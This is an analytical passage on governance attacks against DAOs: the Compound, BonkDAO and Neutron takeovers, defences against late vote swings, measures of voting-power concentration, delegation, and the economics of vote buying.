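Nine days later the group submitted Proposal 289, which asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million and more than five times the original request. Lewellen objected that the voting would fall on a weekend, when fewer members were watching.

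With 34 minutes left, only about 118,600 votes were in favour, almost exactly as many as in the previous ballot, which failed. Pahari and colleagues found from the ledger that another 563,591 votes in favour then arrived, about 82% of the final total in favour. The last came eight minutes before the close. Rekt (2024), a website that covers cryptocurrency thefts, gives the result as 682,191 to 633,636, a margin of 48,555. Dotcom counts 57 addresses that voted, though about 290,000 held COMP.

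Opponents had also underestimated how many votes the group held. Forum members suspected about 325,000, but Pahari and colleagues traced more than 680,000 to 29 addresses. The group had bought most of these tokens through exchanges over four months and borrowed about 118,000 from Compound itself. A balance snapshot offered no protection because the group had the tokens before the vote.

Pahari and colleagues write that opposition shrank with each attempt, and suggest that members expected the third to fail like the others. But opposition fell from about 710,000 votes in May to 578,660 in the second ballot, then rose to 633,636 in the third. The May level of opposition would still have defeated Proposal 289. An hour before the close, the proposal was far short of its quorum, so a member who checked the running total would have had little reason to pay to add a vote against it.

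Humpy denied attacking the DAO. According to *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, Humpy had described the plan on 9 July as simply a proposal that needed investment. Lewellen considered it a governance attack. The group had followed the voting rules, but it would have gained control of money and votes that belonged to all members.

Compound still had time to negotiate before the proposal took effect. On 29 July its head of business development, Bryan Colligan, offered a new product that would pay 30% of Compound's current and future reserves to holders who staked COMP. In return, Humpy had to cancel Proposal 289 by the end of the day. Haig explains in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* that Compound's team would otherwise use its own multisig to install a new voting contract that stripped the proposer of power.

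Humpy cancelled the proposal. CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) reported that COMP rose 5.6% to $51.27 on the news. The treasury kept its 499,000 COMP, but the group had used a disputed victory to extract a promise of payments to stakers. Other stakers would share these payments in proportion to their holdings, which makes the settlement fairer than the original proposal, though a holder as large as Humpy would receive a large share. Blockworks' *Compound considers fee redistribution after $24M COMP truce* adds that a staking product was already on Compound's roadmap. The DAO later appointed a veto holder.

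### Rules against late swings

A late swing works because the other side has no time to respond. Only four of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined have a rule against it.

Angle, Origin and Frax add two days of voting if a proposal reaches its quorum late. This would have applied to Proposal 289, which was still more than 280,000 votes short of its quorum with 34 minutes left. Opponents would have needed about 49,000 more votes, and in May they had cast about 76,000 more than their final total on Proposal 289. Pahari and colleagues reasonably conclude that the attack would probably have failed. But the extension doesn't help when a proposal reaches its quorum early and the lead changes near the end. A DAO could instead extend the vote after any late change of lead, but this would cause more delays.

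On the last day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. The 563,591 late votes for Proposal 289 would not have counted under this rule. Supporters have to vote early enough for opponents to respond. The rule favours the status quo, which is usually safer when someone is trying to empty a treasury. It is less helpful when members urgently need to pass something, such as a new voting contract to shut out an attacker, because a large holder can block it on the last day and supporters can't respond.

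Late votes can also come from defenders. At Indexed Finance, a portfolio management project, a prominent member noticed a malicious proposal and raised the alarm, and many members voted against it at the last minute. Lido's rule would have allowed those votes. Arbitrum's rule for electing its Security Council, which gradually reduces the weight of late votes to zero, would have made them count for less if Indexed had used it for proposals. Discounting late votes makes more sense in an election, where there is no "against" option to protect.

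Illuvium, a gaming project, hides all votes until voting ends. This prevents a late voter from seeing how many votes it would take to win, and keeps opponents from becoming complacent when the running total looks safe. It also means opponents can't see a threatening total in time to organise. Illuvium votes off-chain, and Pahari and colleagues warn that hiding votes on-chain can be expensive.

Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova propose ending a vote as soon as the result is clear enough, whether the proposal is winning or losing. If *N* accounts might vote, they measure the strength of the evidence as:

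*(lead² ÷ votes cast) × (N ÷ (N − votes cast))*

Suppose 100 of 500 accounts have voted, 60 for and 40 against. The lead is 20, so the first part is 4, the second is 1.25 and their product is 5. Voting ends once this product exceeds a threshold, which falls to zero at the deadline.

The rule was tested on 466 past Polkadot votes after being set up with earlier ones. With a 2% error tolerance, it would have decided the typical proposal on day 11 of 28, and its decision would have differed from the final majority of accounts in 1.7% of cases. Polkadot counts tokens rather than accounts, with extra weight for tokens locked longer, and its official results disagree with the majority of accounts about 17% of the time.

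Early closing might have rejected Proposal 289 before the last half hour. However, the method relies on supporters and opponents voting at similar times, which they didn't do in that vote. A group that votes early could also close the ballot before others hear of it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest experiments to see how voters would adapt.

### Approval without reading

Higher turnout would not have prevented the 2023 attack on Tornado Cash, because members approved a proposal that looked familiar and the attacker then swapped its code. According to Dotcom, the new code gave the attacker control of the members' locked tokens, and therefore a majority of the votes. The attacker sold tokens for about $1 million, roughly half the estimated loss.

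Members had the same reason not to read the code as small holders have not to vote. Checking it takes expertise and time, everyone shares the benefit, and each member can hope that somebody else has done it. A familiar description makes skipping the check more tempting. More votes from members who trusted the description would only have increased the majority in favour.

Dotcom recommends analysing each proposal's code carefully and using standard templates, which leave less room for tricks. A DAO can also make sure that the code it executes is the code its members approved. Sigma Prime, Dotcom's firm, helped Aave's team practise by submitting a mix of genuine and decoy proposals for them to tell apart. This drill tests whether anyone is actually reading the proposals, which turnout figures can't measure.

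## Takeovers of organisations whose votes are cheaper than their assets

In February 2022 an attacker took over Build Finance, a DAO that funded new blockchain projects, by acquiring enough of its governance token, BUILD, to pass their own proposal. Too few members voted against it, and the attacker used no software bug or flash loan. The proposal gave the attacker control of the contract that issues BUILD. The attacker then created new tokens, sold them to BUILD's trading pools, and took nearly $500,000.

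The group behind Compound's Proposal 289 held tokens worth more than $30 million. Build Finance cost far less to capture because it was small and hardly anyone was watching it. In 2026 attackers took over at least five more organisations by vote, and in two of them the winning votes cost less than 1% of the value of the assets the attackers gained control of.

### How votes become cheap

When a project's users leave, its token usually loses value, but its quorum stays at the same number of tokens or the same share of them. Reaching the quorum therefore becomes cheaper.

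Moonwell, a lending service, required a quorum of 40 million MFAM tokens for decisions about its markets on the Moonriver blockchain. By March 2026 the token's price had fallen so far that an attacker bought 40 million for about $1,800, as Batycka reports in *Moonwell hit by governance attack*, and brought a malicious proposal to quorum in roughly 11 minutes. The proposal would have given the attacker control of seven lending markets that held about $1.08 million.

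Customers' deposits are mostly in other currencies, so they don't shrink when the governance token falls. Ordinary investors have no right to spend those deposits, so they have no reason to bid the token up to the deposits' value. They will pay only for the income or influence the token brings, whereas a thief values it at everything the vote can reach. If the treasury belongs to the token holders, honest buyers have a reason to support the token's price. At DigixDAO, where members dissolved the organisation and shared out its money, anyone who bought tokens for less than their share of the treasury stood to gain honestly.

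Fewer people watch a project's governance as its token price falls. Developers move on, delegates stop reading the forum, and a holder whose tokens have lost 99% of their value has almost nothing left to protect. The project could raise its quorum as the price falls, but it would then need more votes just as its voters were leaving. The depositors have the most to lose, and many of them have no votes. They could buy some as cheaply as the attacker did, but only if they heard about the proposal in time.

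Token holders did learn of an attack in time to stop it at hyUSD, a token on the Reserve platform that had been dormant for over a year. In the first half of 2026 an attacker proposed replacing two of its main contracts with unverified code, which put about $80,000 of assets and the governance tokens staked on hyUSD at risk. According to Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026), monitoring software alerted Reserve's developers as soon as the proposal appeared, and they warned the community on Telegram. Holders of RSR, Reserve's governance token, staked enough to outweigh the attacker, who gave up within 24 hours. Hypernative sells the monitoring software, so it has an interest in crediting the software for the outcome.

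### BonkDAO

BonkDAO, which manages funds for the joke cryptocurrency BONK, lost about $20 million on 6 July 2026. BONK had fallen far below its peak, but the project had not been abandoned, since the currency's total value was still roughly $400 million, judging by Hypernative's figures.

On 30 June someone using an anonymous wallet submitted a proposal that promised to reward members who voted yes. It also transferred 4.43 trillion BONK from the treasury to a wallet that the attacker controlled. Halborn, a security firm, describes the transfer as a hidden clause. Rekt's *BonkDAO* points out that it appeared in the proposal's list of actions, where anybody who read past the headline could have found it. Members had about six days to read the proposal.

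A proposal needed votes from 1% of the BONK supply. Shortly before the vote closed, the attacker gathered just over that amount in a second wallet, buying most of the tokens on exchanges and, according to Rekt, borrowing the rest. Halborn puts the cost at about $4.4 million and Hypernative at $4.1 million. The final count was 882 billion BONK in favour and 0.7 billion against. Halborn found only six voting wallets that did not belong to the attacker, although the organisation had 18,000 members, according to Rekt.

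BonkDAO had no timelock, so the tokens left the treasury as soon as the vote closed. Rekt values them at $19.3 million and QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) at $21.2 million. BonkDAO made its first public statement about eight hours later.

The organisation was vulnerable because it combined a quorum of 1% with a treasury several times that size, inattentive members and immediate execution. The attacker needed 1% of all BONK and took about 5%, so the attack returned about five times its cost. A falling token price doesn't explain this, because a change in the price would have changed the value of both amounts by the same proportion.

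The attacker probably recovered most of the $4.4 million. Hypernative says the voting tokens were withdrawn after the vote, and Rekt reports that the voting wallet sold $5.3 million of BONK about an hour after the theft, before most holders knew of it. The attacker had more trouble cashing out the stolen tokens. About $188,000 of them went to an exchange, and the rest went into a multisig whose three keyholders were all wallets linked to the attacker. The exchanges Upbit and Kraken paused BONK withdrawals. BonkDAO notified the police. The Defiant's *BonkDAO Treasury Drained of $20M via Malicious Proposal* adds that BonkDAO said it had identified the exchange wallets used to buy the votes.

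### Term Finance, YAM and Hifi

The votes at Term Finance, a lending service, cost far less. In August 2026 an attacker spent about $951 on Term Finance's thinly traded governance token, won control of votes over its vaults and took about $8.5 million from them, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026). Whale Alert, which tracks large cryptocurrency transfers, was summarising a single news report, so the $951 figure deserves less trust than the BonkDAO figures, which several security firms reconstructed.

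Thin trading normally makes a majority more expensive to buy, but the attacker at Term evidently needed so few tokens that it made little difference. The loss also fell on the vaults, which users fund, and users could have avoided it only by watching the votes of a token they might not own. Term Labs, the developer, responded by revoking the governance roles and closing the affected vaults to new deposits, though existing users could still withdraw. If it had revoked those roles a month earlier, the attacker would presumably have gained nothing of value from the $951 of tokens.

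Early in September an attacker tried to take over YAM Finance. *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt* (2026) reports that the attacker held about 504,000 YAM, enough to submit a proposal and reach the quorum alone. If passed, the proposal would put the attacker in line to become administrator of YAM's timelock, which could give them control of the DAO's contracts and treasury. About $337,000 was at risk. Whale Alert published this account before the vote was decided, and the outcome remains unconfirmed.

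A timelock offers little protection once an attacker becomes its administrator. The winner could have used a brief majority to keep power, as at Steem.

An attacker at Hifi Finance, where users post collateral, also appears to have used one vote to secure lasting control. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (29 October 2026) relies on a blockchain researcher known as Spreek, who says four transfers through the payment-hiding service Tornado Cash financed last-minute votes. After winning, the attacker created 25 million governance tokens, and then about $1 million of users' collateral moved out. The new tokens would presumably have let the attacker win later votes too. EconoTimes does not say what the votes cost or report that anyone stopped the attack.

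### Neutron and the Cosmos Hub halt

Neutron is a blockchain in the Cosmos family, whose members can send assets to one another. In June 2026 it entered what its team called a long-term maintenance phase. Applications on it still held millions of dollars, and its token holders could still vote on who controlled those applications.

In September an attacker submitted a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover" on the Neutron network. According to Antipov's Russian-language *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак* (2026), it looked like an experiment with AI and blockchain governance, but it replaced the administrators of two applications, the exchange Astroport and the staking service Drop. The applications had their own multisig, but a vote of the whole network took precedence over it. Their users therefore depended on how holders of Neutron's token, NTRN, voted,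 however carefully the applications chose their keyholders.

The accounts of this takeover and of the other four cases from July to October do not report that attackers used AI tools, despite the proposal's title. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) records a $4.7 million theft in which attackers did use AI tools, but they exploited flaws in old code and did not need a vote.

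The attacker bought 31.6 million NTRN for $20,199 about 11 minutes before voting closed and staked them immediately. The new stake counted, so Neutron evidently took no balance snapshot when voting began. A snapshot would have forced the attacker to buy earlier, leaving opponents time to notice and respond. According to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage* (2026), the proposal was also on an expedited schedule, which gave members less time to examine it.

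Higher turnout might have defeated this attack, but it would not have made Neutron secure. The security firm GoPlus estimated that all the staked NTRN protecting the network was worth about $113,000, while a winning vote could give control of about $9.4 million in assets. Even if every staker had opposed the proposal, an attacker could have outvoted them with tokens that, at the quoted price, were worth little more than 1% of those assets. Buying that many tokens would have pushed up the price, but the price could have risen many times over before the attack became unprofitable.

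The theft took less than half an hour. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, puts the assets taken at $4.9 million from Astroport and $4.4 million from Drop. Neutron's operators then paused their blockchain, which trapped about $5 million on it. By then some of the money had reached the Cosmos Hub, a related blockchain. The Hub's validators, who run the computers that add blocks, halted it too and trapped another $2.2 million in ATOM, the Hub's currency. About $1.8 million had already reached Ethereum. Another $300,000 was still in transit, and the operators planned to refund it to the Hub.

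The Hub had no flaw, but nobody could use it for 24 hours and 48 minutes. After the restart, validators moved the attacker's ATOM to a multisig so they could return it. Antipov and Whale Alert put the amount at about 1.23 million ATOM, while White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* gives 1.73 million. The halt recovered more than the attacker kept, but a few companies had to agree to override the ledger.

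### The 2026 cases compared

Two more cases are known only in outline. The Defiant mentions a June takeover of pools for a token called TOP, linked to the exchange Balancer, that caused a loss of $1.58 million. In August the exchange Binance reported helping to stop a suspicious proposal at a DAO it did not name. Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, puts that DAO's treasury at about $1.2 million and says fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect.

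| Target | Date in 2026 | Cost of the votes | Value within reach | Lost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hyUSD | First half | Not reported | About $80,000, plus staked tokens | Nothing | Token holders outvoted the attacker |
| Moonwell | March | About $1,800 | $1.08 million | None reported | Most later votes opposed it and a veto was available; final result unconfirmed |
| TOP token pools | June | Not reported | Not reported | $1.58 million | Not reported |
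| BonkDAO | July | $4.1–4.4 million, probably mostly recovered | About $20 million | About $20 million | Nothing; the attacker took nearly the whole treasury |
| Term Finance | August | About $951 | At least $8.5 million | $8.5 million | The developer revoked governance roles after the theft |
| Unnamed DAO | August | Not reported | About $1.2 million | None reported | Binance noticed the proposal and helped to stop it |
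| YAM Finance | September | Not reported | About $337,000 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Neutron | September | About $20,200 | About $9.5 million | $1.8 million moved out | Operators halted Neutron and the Cosmos Hub |
| Hifi Finance | October | Not reported | At least $1 million | About $1 million | Not reported |

Members or outsiders noticed the hyUSD, Moonwell and Binance cases before the proposals took effect. At BonkDAO, the proposal was public for six days and nobody raised an alarm that members heeded. At Neutron, the decisive purchase came so late that even an attentive opponent would have had only minutes to respond.

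### Why ratios of loss to cost mislead

Reports of these takeovers often compare the loss with the price of the votes. At Term the loss was almost 9,000 times the price, and at BonkDAO it was about five times. At Neutron the assets in the contracts were worth about 470 times what the attacker paid, but the amount taken was only about 90 times that. None of these ratios measures the return a typical attacker can expect.

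Successful attacks are much more likely to make the news than failed ones, which can make attacks look more profitable than they are. Suppose someone spends $2,000 on votes in each of 20 organisations, fails in 19 of them and takes $100,000 from the last. If the voting tokens end up worthless, the attacker has spent $40,000 and made 2.5 times that, but a news story about the one success would report a return of 50 times. The survey by Feichtinger and colleagues included some failed attacks, but a proposal that fails for lack of votes may leave no trace except an entry on a voting website. Some small thefts from abandoned projects probably go unreported too.

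The reported loss also differs from the attacker's gain, because it values stolen tokens at the market price, and the BonkDAO attacker could hardly sell 5% of all BONK without driving that price down. The purchase price of the votes overstates their cost if the attacker can resell them, as the BonkDAO attacker apparently did. Neither figure includes the work of preparing an attack and hiding the money, or the risk of arrest.

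These corrections matter much more for BonkDAO than for Term. If the BonkDAO attacker had expected to lose the whole $4.4 million, the attack would have been worth trying only with a better than one-in-five chance of success. At Term's reported figures, an attacker could fail thousands of times for each success and still make money, so unreported failures are unlikely to change the conclusion that the votes were dangerously cheap.

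The cases can't establish how common such takeovers are. That would require a count of the organisations with equally cheap votes that nobody attacked.

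## Large holders and delegates

A DAO's founders, investors and best-known delegates may already have enough votes to run it for years without breaking any rules. This becomes capture only if they use those votes against the other members.

### Measuring concentration

Take an invented DAO with five holders, who own 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 tokens.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to compare incomes and wealth, is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one party owns everything:

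*Gini = sum of the differences between every pair of holders ÷ (number of holders × total tokens)*

Here the differences add up to 140, so the coefficient is 140 ÷ (5 × 100), or 0.28.

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties who together hold a majority. Here it is 2, because the largest holder and one of the 20-token holders together have 60 tokens. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) traces the measure to Srinivasan and Lee in 2017 and cautions that it gives no information about anyone outside that group.

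Both measures treat every holder as independent. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, count parties with the same interests as one bloc. In the simplest version of their measure, only the largest bloc matters:

*voting-bloc entropy = −log₂(largest bloc's share of the tokens)*

Higher entropy means power is more spread out. If the five holders all want different things, the largest bloc is the 40-token holder alone, and the entropy is 1.32.

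Small changes to the invented DAO affect the three measures very differently:

| Change | Gini | Nakamoto | Voting-bloc entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 2 | 1.32 |
| 95 people join with almost no tokens | 0.96 | 2 | 1.32 |
| The largest holder spreads 40 tokens evenly over four addresses | 0.15 | 4 | 1.32 |
| The largest holder and a 20-token holder always vote together | 0.28 | 2 | 0.74 |

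Published Gini coefficients for DAOs are often around 0.99, higher than for wealth in any country. This is probably less alarming than it sounds because, as in the second row, hundreds of thousands of addresses hold only a few dollars' worth of tokens, which raises the coefficient without changing who wins votes. In the third row, power looks more dispersed even though the same person controls the same tokens. The same would happen if one operator ran many AI agents with a vote each. Voting-bloc entropy is unaffected, as long as researchers can tell which accounts act together.

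Fábrega and colleagues can't observe what voters want, so they estimate it from voting records, usually by sorting voters into three groups over ten proposals at a time. They tested this method on Uniswap, where preliminary polls are supposed to build agreement before the binding vote. As they expected, average entropy was lower in the binding votes (0.66) than in the polls (0.78).

The test also shows a weakness in the measure, which counts agreement as concentration. If a thousand unconnected members all voted against an obvious theft, the entropy would be zero, the same as if one person owned every token. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving uncontroversial proposals less weight, and they warn against using the estimates to compare DAOs directly.

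### How few parties decide

Studies since 2021 have measured different things, but nearly all of them find that a few parties can decide most votes. *Decentralised Finance's timocratic governance* (Barbereau, Smethurst and colleagues, 2023) examined who owned the tokens of nine financial projects. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) examined both token ownership and the votes that delegates hold. Their results appear below with those of three studies mentioned earlier.

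| Study | Sample | Data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbereau and colleagues | Nine projects | August 2021 | Fewer than 100 addresses held a majority at eight of them |
| *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* | Compound, Uniswap and ENS | March 2022 | 8, 11 and 18 delegates held a majority of delegated votes |
| Falk and colleagues | 449 proposals at Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap | December 2022 | The top three or four voters could decide almost every vote |
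| Messias and Ide | Compound, Uniswap and ENS, among others | June 2025 | 13, 16 and 1 delegates held a majority of delegated votes |
| Pahari and colleagues | 48 DAOs | September 2025 | The top ten held more than half of the voting power at 39 of them |

Over three years, the number of delegates needed for a majority rose by five at both Compound and Uniswap, to 13 and 16 respectively. Power has spread a little, but groups that small can still easily coordinate.

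Treasury tokens may explain the fall from 18 delegates to one at ENS. Pahari and colleagues found that ENS was the only one of their 48 DAOs that had let treasury tokens register to vote. If the treasury assigned a large block of tokens to one address, that address would look like an overwhelmingly popular delegate. This is a guess, but it shows why anyone counting addresses should also check who controls them.

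Counting every large holder can make voting power look more concentrated than it is. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) found 55 addresses with enough UNI to make a proposal at Uniswap, with a combined share of 73.8%. Excluding exchanges and addresses that cannot vote left 47 addresses with a combined share of 29.1%. Power can also look more dispersed than it is if one person is counted as several voters. In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper on four projects in 2022 and 2023, Born, Gati and colleagues could not identify about a third of the top voters, some of whom may be the same person.

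Falk and colleagues identified many of the decisive voters at Compound and Uniswap by finding, for each proposal, the smallest group of voters who could have passed it on their own. At Compound, this group included the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet on 66 of 141 proposals, the investment firm Polychain Capital on 61 and the founder, Robert Leshner, on 53. At Uniswap, the venture capital firm a16z was in it on 15 of 29 proposals, and so were university blockchain clubs.

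Large voters dominate in broader samples too. *Slaying the Dragon* cites an analysis of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues, in which voters with more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) looked at contributors, who have a vested interest in the project. Contributors held a majority on average in at least 7.54% of DAOs, and in 20.41% they had decided at least one proposal by themselves. By that count, contributors don't usually control a DAO alone, but it isn't rare for them to do so.

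Spreading tokens widely at the start has not prevented concentration. Yearn Finance and SushiSwap set aside no tokens for their teams or early investors, yet Barbereau and colleagues found that ownership soon became about as concentrated as in other projects. The one exception among the nine projects they studied was Synthetix, where a majority required over 4,400 addresses. Synthetix counts the square root of a holder's tokens, so this result holds only if large holders don't split their tokens among many addresses.

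Barbereau and colleagues call this kind of rule "timocratic", after a regime in Plato's *Republic* whose rulers secretly accumulate private wealth. Small holders can still vote, even if their votes seldom matter. The system would degenerate into an oligarchy if large holders used their majority to make votes harder for others to acquire or use.

### Delegation

Delegation lets token holders who don't follow a DAO's affairs assign their votes to someone who does. The holders keep their tokens and can take their votes back at any time.

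Suppose that 60 of a DAO's 100 tokens belong to people who never vote, and that four active members have 10 each. Fábrega and colleagues treat the non-voters as a single bloc, which they call the "inactivity whale", because none of them has much at stake. If the non-voters split their voting power equally among three new delegates who disagree with one another, turnout rises from 40% to 100%. The largest bloc shrinks from 60 tokens to 20, and the entropy rises from 0.74 to 2.32.

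If the non-voters all choose the same delegate instead, turnout also reaches 100%, but that delegate wins every vote. The entropy stays at 0.74, because the formula gives the same result whether nobody votes with those 60 tokens or one delegate votes with all of them. Neither turnout nor entropy is enough to tell whether delegation has made a DAO harder to capture.

Real DAOs lie between these extremes. Pahari and colleagues compared the ten largest delegates with the ten largest direct voters. The delegates' combined share of the votes was more than five percentage points higher in a fifth of the DAOs, and 19.5 points higher at Gitcoin, which funds software projects. Delegation made almost no difference in about 40% of the DAOs that had it, because holders often didn't use it.

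Power becomes concentrated partly because most DAOs make holders assign all their votes to one delegate. The exception is 0x, a trading project, which lets holders choose several. It was the only DAO where Pahari and colleagues found that delegation spread power out.

The websites where holders choose delegates may also concentrate votes. Tally, a widely used site, lists the delegates with the most votes first by default. Messias and Ide argue that this brings those delegates even more votes, whether or not they share the holders' priorities. They base this on the site's design and on research into rankings in online shops, so the size of the effect is unknown. At ENS, 6,614 addresses had chosen the same delegate.

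Many apparent delegates do not represent anyone else. In Messias and Ide's data, 92% of delegations at Uniswap were from an address to itself, which is how a holder there registers to vote. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* found that delegates who got at least half their votes from a single address held over 90% of delegated votes at Compound and Uniswap. In many of these cases, holder and delegate may have been the same party. At ENS, by contrast, delegates with broader support held about 60% of the votes.

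### Cardano's departing representatives

Events on the Cardano blockchain in late 2026 show how slowly holders react even when a delegate announces that it is leaving. Holders of Cardano's currency, ada, assign their votes to representatives, who decide on treasury spending. Two of the largest representatives were the company EMURGO and Yoroi, a wallet application. By late October, they had announced that they would step down on 30 November and abstain on treasury requests until then, except in extraordinary cases. Yoroi said it did not want to commit the treasury to spending that would outlast its term.

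In mid-November EMURGO and Yoroi still held 601 million ada in delegated votes, according to DRepTalk's *EMURGO and Yoroi plan to deregister as DReps on 30 November*. That was about 11% of all the votes that representatives held. A treasury withdrawal needs 67%, so the two had roughly a third of the votes needed to block one.

At least some holders heard the news, and EMURGO asked them to choose new representatives. EMURGO's delegated votes fell from 300.8 million to 210.7 million in about a month, the largest drop of any representative. Yoroi's fell by only 15.8 million, so it still had 96% of its earlier votes two weeks before it was due to leave.

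Cardano's rules may encourage this inattention. Holders can withdraw their staking rewards only after assigning their vote to a representative or choosing a standing option, such as always abstaining. This rule produces high delegation figures, but it can't make people follow what their representative does. Only 196 representatives had voted in the preceding two months, the fewest since January 2025.

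EMURGO and Yoroi also kept the power to decide what counted as extraordinary. They abstained on one request, but both supported spending 9.6 million ada on an evidence management system for police forces, which EMURGO called a strategic imperative for Cardano's standing with institutions. The two departing representatives therefore used hundreds of millions of votes that belonged to other people on a request they had themselves judged exceptional. There is no sign that either gained from the project, so this isn't a case of capture.

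### Large holders as defenders

Large holders lose the most if a project fails, so they have the best reason to read proposals. A large holder can also outvote a raider without getting thousands of small holders to vote. At BonkDAO in July 2026, a single member with slightly more than 1% of the tokens could have stopped the $20 million theft by voting against it.

In the DAOs that Falk and colleagues studied, changing most results would have cost an outsider hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because some voters held very many votes. Born and colleagues cite a theoretical paper in which Ferreira and Li find that centralised control is optimal for an autonomous organisation.

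Some evidence suggests that large delegates don't routinely override everyone else. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* compared the biggest delegates, who together held at least 90% of the votes, with all the others. The two groups disagreed on only 6 of 84 proposals at Compound and 1 of 10 at Uniswap. Larger delegates tended to vote more often, although Uniswap's second largest had never voted.

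However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most proposals go through discussion and a preliminary poll before a binding vote, and Falk and colleagues found that almost all proposals that reach a binding vote pass by a wide margin. Proposals that large delegates oppose may be dropped before then, so the voting record would not show the delegates' influence.

### Outside interests

A holder who loses money when a DAO is harmed may still earn more from the harm elsewhere. Supporting a harmful proposal pays if:

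*outside gain > holder's share of the tokens × total loss in their value*

If the proposal would destroy $10 million of value, a holder with 10% of the tokens needs an outside gain of more than $1 million to benefit. A holder with 60% needs more than $6 million, so by this calculation the largest holders need the largest incentive to support it.

Large holders share in any loss their votes cause, but low turnout weakens this deterrent. If only 5% of the tokens vote, someone with 3% wins every ballot but bears only 3% of the loss. On a proposal that loses token holders $10 million, that voter loses $300,000 and profits if their outside gain is any larger. For example, Humpy's group, a large holder at Compound, stood to gain control of far more tokens through its own fund.

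Delegates may own no tokens, in which case they risk only their reputation and the votes delegated to them. Messias and Ide cite a study of Uniswap by Bongaerts and colleagues, which found that delegates with very few votes of their own attracted a disproportionate share of delegations. Intermediaries can separate votes from ownership on a larger scale. Convex, which locks up tokens for users who want the income without the lock-up period, held 53% of the votes at the exchange Curve in September 2025, while its users bore the risk of a fall in the token's price.

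Some outside interests are easy to find on the ledger. *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues, 2025) examines addresses that hold governance tokens in several projects at once. But a company's contracts and shareholdings don't appear on the ledger. Compound was one of the main clients of Gauntlet, its most frequent decisive voter. Gauntlet therefore had more at stake than the price of the token, though that doesn't mean it voted badly.

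In February 2023, Uniswap's members argued over a large holder's outside investment as they voted on whether to launch the exchange on another blockchain, BNB Chain. Members would still make decisions on Ethereum, so Uniswap needed a messaging service to send those decisions to BNB Chain. The proposal named Wormhole, a service backed by the investment firm Jump Capital. a16z, a large holder of UNI, had invested in a competitor, LayerZero, and voted against the proposal. The chosen service would earn little in fees but would gain a valuable endorsement from Uniswap.

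a16z's financial interest is hard to separate from its honest opinion, since a firm that invests in a technology presumably thinks well of it. a16z lost the vote. It had assigned more than half of its votes at Uniswap and Compound to delegates, and had promised not to withdraw them for at least six months, even if the delegates always voted against its wishes. Several delegates, mostly university clubs, supported the proposal with votes that a16z could otherwise have cast against it.

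## Vote buying and bribery markets

Someone who wants a particular result but has too few tokens can pay other holders for their votes. The buyer needs no collateral and loses nothing if the token's price falls, because the sellers keep their tokens. It can still be rational for the sellers to sell their votes for far less than the decision will cost them.

### Why votes sell for so little

A holder who thinks only about money should sell a vote if:

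*payment > chance that this vote decides the result × holder's loss if the buyer wins*

Suppose 10,000 people each hold 1,000 tokens worth $1 apiece, and a proposal would halve the token's price. Each holder would lose $500 if it passed. If a holder thinks their vote has a one-in-1,000 chance of deciding the result, selling it costs them 50 cents on average, so an offer of $1 is worth taking. The buyer can then get a majority of 5,001 votes for $5,001 and cause $5 million in losses.

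The price is low because each seller considers only their own loss. A vote that decides the result also costs the other 9,999 holders $500 each, and neither the buyer nor the seller has to compensate them.

Feichtinger and colleagues point out that delegates who own few tokens may accept even smaller bribes per vote. But most delegates are publicly known, and one who took a bribe could lose their reputation and future income, and might face criminal charges.

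The $1 price also depends on what holders believe. Somebody who knows that the buyer is exactly one vote short should ask for $500.

### Paying only for decisive votes

In theory, a buyer can promise every voter the full $500 if their vote is decisive, and never have to pay it. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours voting on whether to sell a shared green area to a developer for a very low price. Say the sale would cost each neighbour $10,000 and needs two votes. The developer offers each of them $1 for voting yes, plus $10,000 if their vote is decisive.

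| The other two neighbours | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | $0 | Gain $1 |
| One votes yes, one votes no | $0 | Gain $1 (lose $10,000, receive $10,001) |
| Both vote yes | Lose $10,000 | Lose $9,999 |

Voting yes leaves a neighbour $1 better off in every row, so all three vote yes. With three votes in favour, no neighbour can change the result alone, and the developer pays $3 for a decision that costs the neighbours $30,000. Talking beforehand doesn't help them, because each would still gain $1 by breaking a promise to vote no.

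Dal Bó proves this for committees of any size and for any majority short of unanimity. If the sale needed all three votes, every yes vote would be decisive and the developer would owe each neighbour the full amount. The proof assumes a single buyer whose promises the voters believe and who can make a payment depend on how everyone voted. It also assumes that voters care about the decision but not about how they themselves voted, and that they cannot sign binding contracts with one another.

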